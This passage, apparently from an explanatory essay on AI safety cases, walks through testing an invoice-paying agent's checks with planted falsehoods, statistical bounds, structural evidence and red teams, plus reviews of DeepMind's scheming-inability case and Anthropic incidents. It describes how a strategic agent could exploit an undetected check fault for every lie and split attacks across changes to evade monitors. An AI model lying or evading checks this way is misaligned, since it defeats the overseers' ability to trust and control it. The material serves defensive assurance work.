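To test much of the tree, the company can have someone from outside the accounts team write false statements into the fields and messages that the agent normally fills in, then count how many lead to an action. The agent isn't involved, so it can't skew the result by behaving well during the test.

| Statement | What makes it false | The boundary holds if |
|---|---|---|
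| "Goods received: yes", €500 or more | One item has no scan | The payment waits |
| "Goods received: yes", under €500 | Nothing arrived | The clerk who audits the payment recognises it as false |
| "This supplier has new bank details" | The supplier never asked for a change | The old account stays on file |
| "Delivery query resolved" | The warehouse has no scan | The next session holds the payment |
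| "Matches order and delivery" | The invoice lists more items than the order | The manager refuses |
| "I need to edit supplier records" | There is no backlog | The administrator refuses |
| "Accounts reconciled" | The bank made a €1 payment that the ledger lacks | The week stays open |
| "We have paid your invoice" | The bank has no such payment | No notice goes out |
| "The bank can't recall this payment" | The bank still can | The clerk phones the bank |
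| "Batch complete" | One email has no ledger entry | The nightly count finds it before morning |

To keep the payment tests harmless, the tester uses a fake supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. The clerks and the manager know that tests take place but not when. The tester keeps a sealed list of the plants so that someone can undo each one afterwards. The tester also records which check stopped each plant. If the bank happens to reject a payment because of a typing error, the plant still counts as a failure of the scan check.

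Suppose the payment service stops all n false delivery statements in a test. If it normally lets through a share p of such statements, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the service lets through under 1% of false statements of that kind. Even a few failures raise that bound substantially.

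| Falsehoods acted on in 300 trials | Share observed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

All 300 trials must test the same kind of falsehood. If the tester spreads them evenly over the ten rows, each row gets 30, and clean results support only a claim of "under 10%" for each. The trials must also vary as much as real invoices do. If a program correctly finds no scan for order 7731, it will do so again on the next 299 attempts, so the repeats add no evidence. For a program, 20 awkward cases, such as a part delivery or two orders on one invoice, are more informative than 300 similar ones.

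Human checks are hard to test because people make too few decisions. The clerk handles about six requests a week to change bank details. If the tester adds one false request a week, 13 clean results in a quarter support only the claim that she misses under 21% of false requests. For that row, the safety case has to rely mainly on the screen, which keeps the account field locked until she has phoned the supplier.

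Small payments need a different test because the company expects most false ones to go out. The tester plants false ones among the payments already selected for audit and counts how many the clerks recognise. If they recognise 40 out of 50, their true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. At 66%, the remaining risk on the card for claim 3b rises from 0.75% to 1.8%.

Where people act on outputs before anyone checks them, the tester also measures how long each planted falsehood goes undiscovered. An average can hide a few that last for months, so it is better to set a deadline and count every falsehood not found by then as a failure. Leaving out those that are never found would make discovery look faster than it is. If clerks discover all of 59 planted falsehoods within five days, the company can be 95% confident that they would discover at least 95% of similar ones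 in that time.

### Why clean trials don't cover a strategic liar

These bounds apply only to falsehoods like the ones the tester chose. Suppose the payment service accepts a single scan for an order that should arrive in two deliveries, and this fault affects one invoice in 500. A test of 300 random trials has a 55% chance of missing it. An agent that makes honest errors will seldom trigger the fault, but an agent that discovers it can use it for every lie. All of that agent's lies would then succeed, even though the boundary passed a test for "under 1%".

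More trials don't solve this, and some claims need an impractical number of them. Supporting RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 figure by observation alone would take about 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years.

The company therefore needs structural evidence, meaning evidence about how the system works whichever invoice the agent picks. For large payments, it has to show that:

- the bank accepts payment orders only from the payment service;
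- the service runs the scan check on every payment of €500 or more, including retries, and compares every item on the order;
- the order number comes from the purchasing system;
- the agent's login can't change the scans, the purchasing system, or the service's code and settings.

An engineer can establish these points by reading the code and the permission settings. Checking the second point would expose the fault with split deliveries, which the random trials would probably miss.

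Barrett and Bloomfield's team takes a similar approach for RobotCorp. It assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the whole review process. Every change goes through the checks, which run where the agent can't write, and a program examines the agent's changes together in case it has split an attack over several of them, so the argument doesn't need a human to outsmart the adversary. The planned tests include attacks in two to five parts and a *red team* (people who attack a system to find its faults) that learns what the checks rejected and then tries again.

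The invoice company could give two testers the register, the rules and the code, and two weeks to try to get a false €5,000 payment out. If they fail, the company can't put a percentage on the result, because the testers didn't draw a random sample. The result shows that two well-informed people found no way to do it in two weeks, but a more capable agent might still find one.

### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

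In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and several colleagues had already reviewed a real safety case from outside. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that to do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, which means knowing where it is running and who is watching. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

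The top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was too broad because the argument covered only scheming. A model can also do harm by mistake, or because an employee gave it too much access. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes. They also couldn't tell what counted as severe harm, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

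Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model couldn't reliably do such tasks, but weak evidence that it would lack situational awareness in real use, where its memory and tools could supply the missing information.

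DeepMind also assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Only the CrowdStrike accident caused losses above the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers chose for severe harm, but one such case is enough to refute the assumption.

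The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already identified half of them. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Their objection to relying on tests alone applies more widely. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of about one in a billion, and no known method can establish that by external testing alone. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion trials without a failure.

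A reviewer of the invoice company's case would probably start with the words "and its suppliers" in the top claim. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own records, which may not show the losses of a supplier that ships goods after a false notice. The company has to ask its suppliers about such losses or remove those words from the claim.

Developers sometimes narrow their own claims. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview three days after the report's date to clarify that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

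### How a sound case stops being true

A sound safety case can become wrong within a few months. For each kind of failure, the company can look for a sign of it and decide in advance when to test again.

| Failure | Sign | When to test again, and what |
|---|---|---|
| A path is missing from the register | Someone acts on a statement that has no row | After any such action, and whenever the agent gets a new tool or reader: the whole register |
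| A check shares a source with the agent | The check and the agent make the same mistake | When a check starts using new data or code: the origin of every input |
| A condition is too weak | A supplier or auditor finds an error that had passed | After each such error: the new condition, on old records as well |
| Exceptions accumulate | More payments skip the check each month, or exceptions outlive their end dates | When exceptions exceed 1% of payments: the row without them |
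| Reviewers stop reading | Decisions get faster, and people approve planted falsehoods | After one approved falsehood in a high-value row: the screen and the number of requests |
| A new model makes different errors | Audits find more false statements or new kinds, or there is no sign at first | Before the new model can pay anyone: every row that relies on audits or people |

A missing path is hard to notice because all the listed checks keep working. Anthropic's case about biological weapons relied partly on classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February before this was fixed,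 rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. The company corrected the rating to low in August.

The gap came from an exception, a flag meant for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the logging that could have exposed the problem. The invoice company could create the same gap if it marked planted statements with a test flag and the payment service skipped its check for any statement with that flag. The payment service should therefore have no access to the list of planted statements, and no exception should be able to turn off the log.

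Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations for harmful content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-team tests. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is less reassuring if Sonnet 5 misses many harmful transcripts. Its miss rate could be measured by planting known harmful transcripts among those it searches.

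In a second incident, a few contractors on the same platforms obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. Almost all of the exposure came from slow discovery, so a safety case that included only the response time would leave out the main weakness.

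After other incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some of the paused environments stay closed until staff have reviewed them by hand. The invoice company could similarly return a row that fails its test to manual work until someone has fixed and re-tested it.

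The safety case itself can introduce a shared source of error. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in such a case, and recommends tracking this material along with changes in assumptions. In the RobotCorp case, what the coding agent writes counts as evidence only after someone has verified it independently, and a register lists each item with the check used to verify it. If the invoice agent helped program the scan check, the agent and the check may miss the same errors.

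A new model is the easiest trigger to define, but it can be hard to notice. Lee and Zhu's team points out that a supplier may update a model outside the control of the company that uses it. The company should ask for a fixed version in its contract and run the same 50 old invoices through the agent every morning to see whether its answers change. Under RobotCorp's rule, an agent loses the right to add code to the product after any change to its model, surrounding software or permissions, and can only propose changes until it passes new tests. After such a change, the invoice agent could likewise fill in fields while a clerk makes the payments.

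Structural evidence mostly remains valid after an update, but the red-team result doesn't, because a more capable agent may find a fault that the testers missed. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) allows no transfer of evidence from one deployment to another, so a subsidiary that adopts the same agent has to test its own warehouse system and its own clerks.

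### Do safety cases inform or reassure?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people's beliefs less accurate and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to defend the claim that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking for problems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan partly agree in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise AI developers for justifying a system after they have built it, which can lead to "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. They want the case to begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one step.

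The RobotCorp exercise shows how writing a safety case early can change a deployment plan. The researchers first asked whether to deploy the coding agent throughout the company. The defeaters they found led them to limit the agent to product code, add controls, and ask only whether to fund further work. They were acting out roles and had no product launch to delay, so a real company might have resisted these changes more.

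Anthropic's reports give evidence for both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because the company disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. But the February rating was wrong for six months, and people who relied on it had more confidence than the facts supported. An instance of Claude with access to internal documents reviewed a draft of the August report and judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it with the report.

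Outside review makes a safety case more likely to be informative. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI that automates AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it found that the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR limited its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not cover the newer Mythos Preview.

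Even a good safety case can fail to inform the person who signs it, so Barrett and Bloomfield's team proposes testing that person too. An expert plants an error in the case and asks the decision-maker to find it, or changes one assumption and asks what follows. The team hasn't tried these tests, so nobody knows how well they would predict good decisions.

A reviewer could easily test the finance director's understanding of the safety case. He could give her a copy in which the scan check takes the order number from the agent's message, and see whether she objects. He could then ask what happens if clerks recognise only 66% of false payments. She doesn't need to recall the 1.8% figure, but she should know that the risk would be more than double what she accepted.
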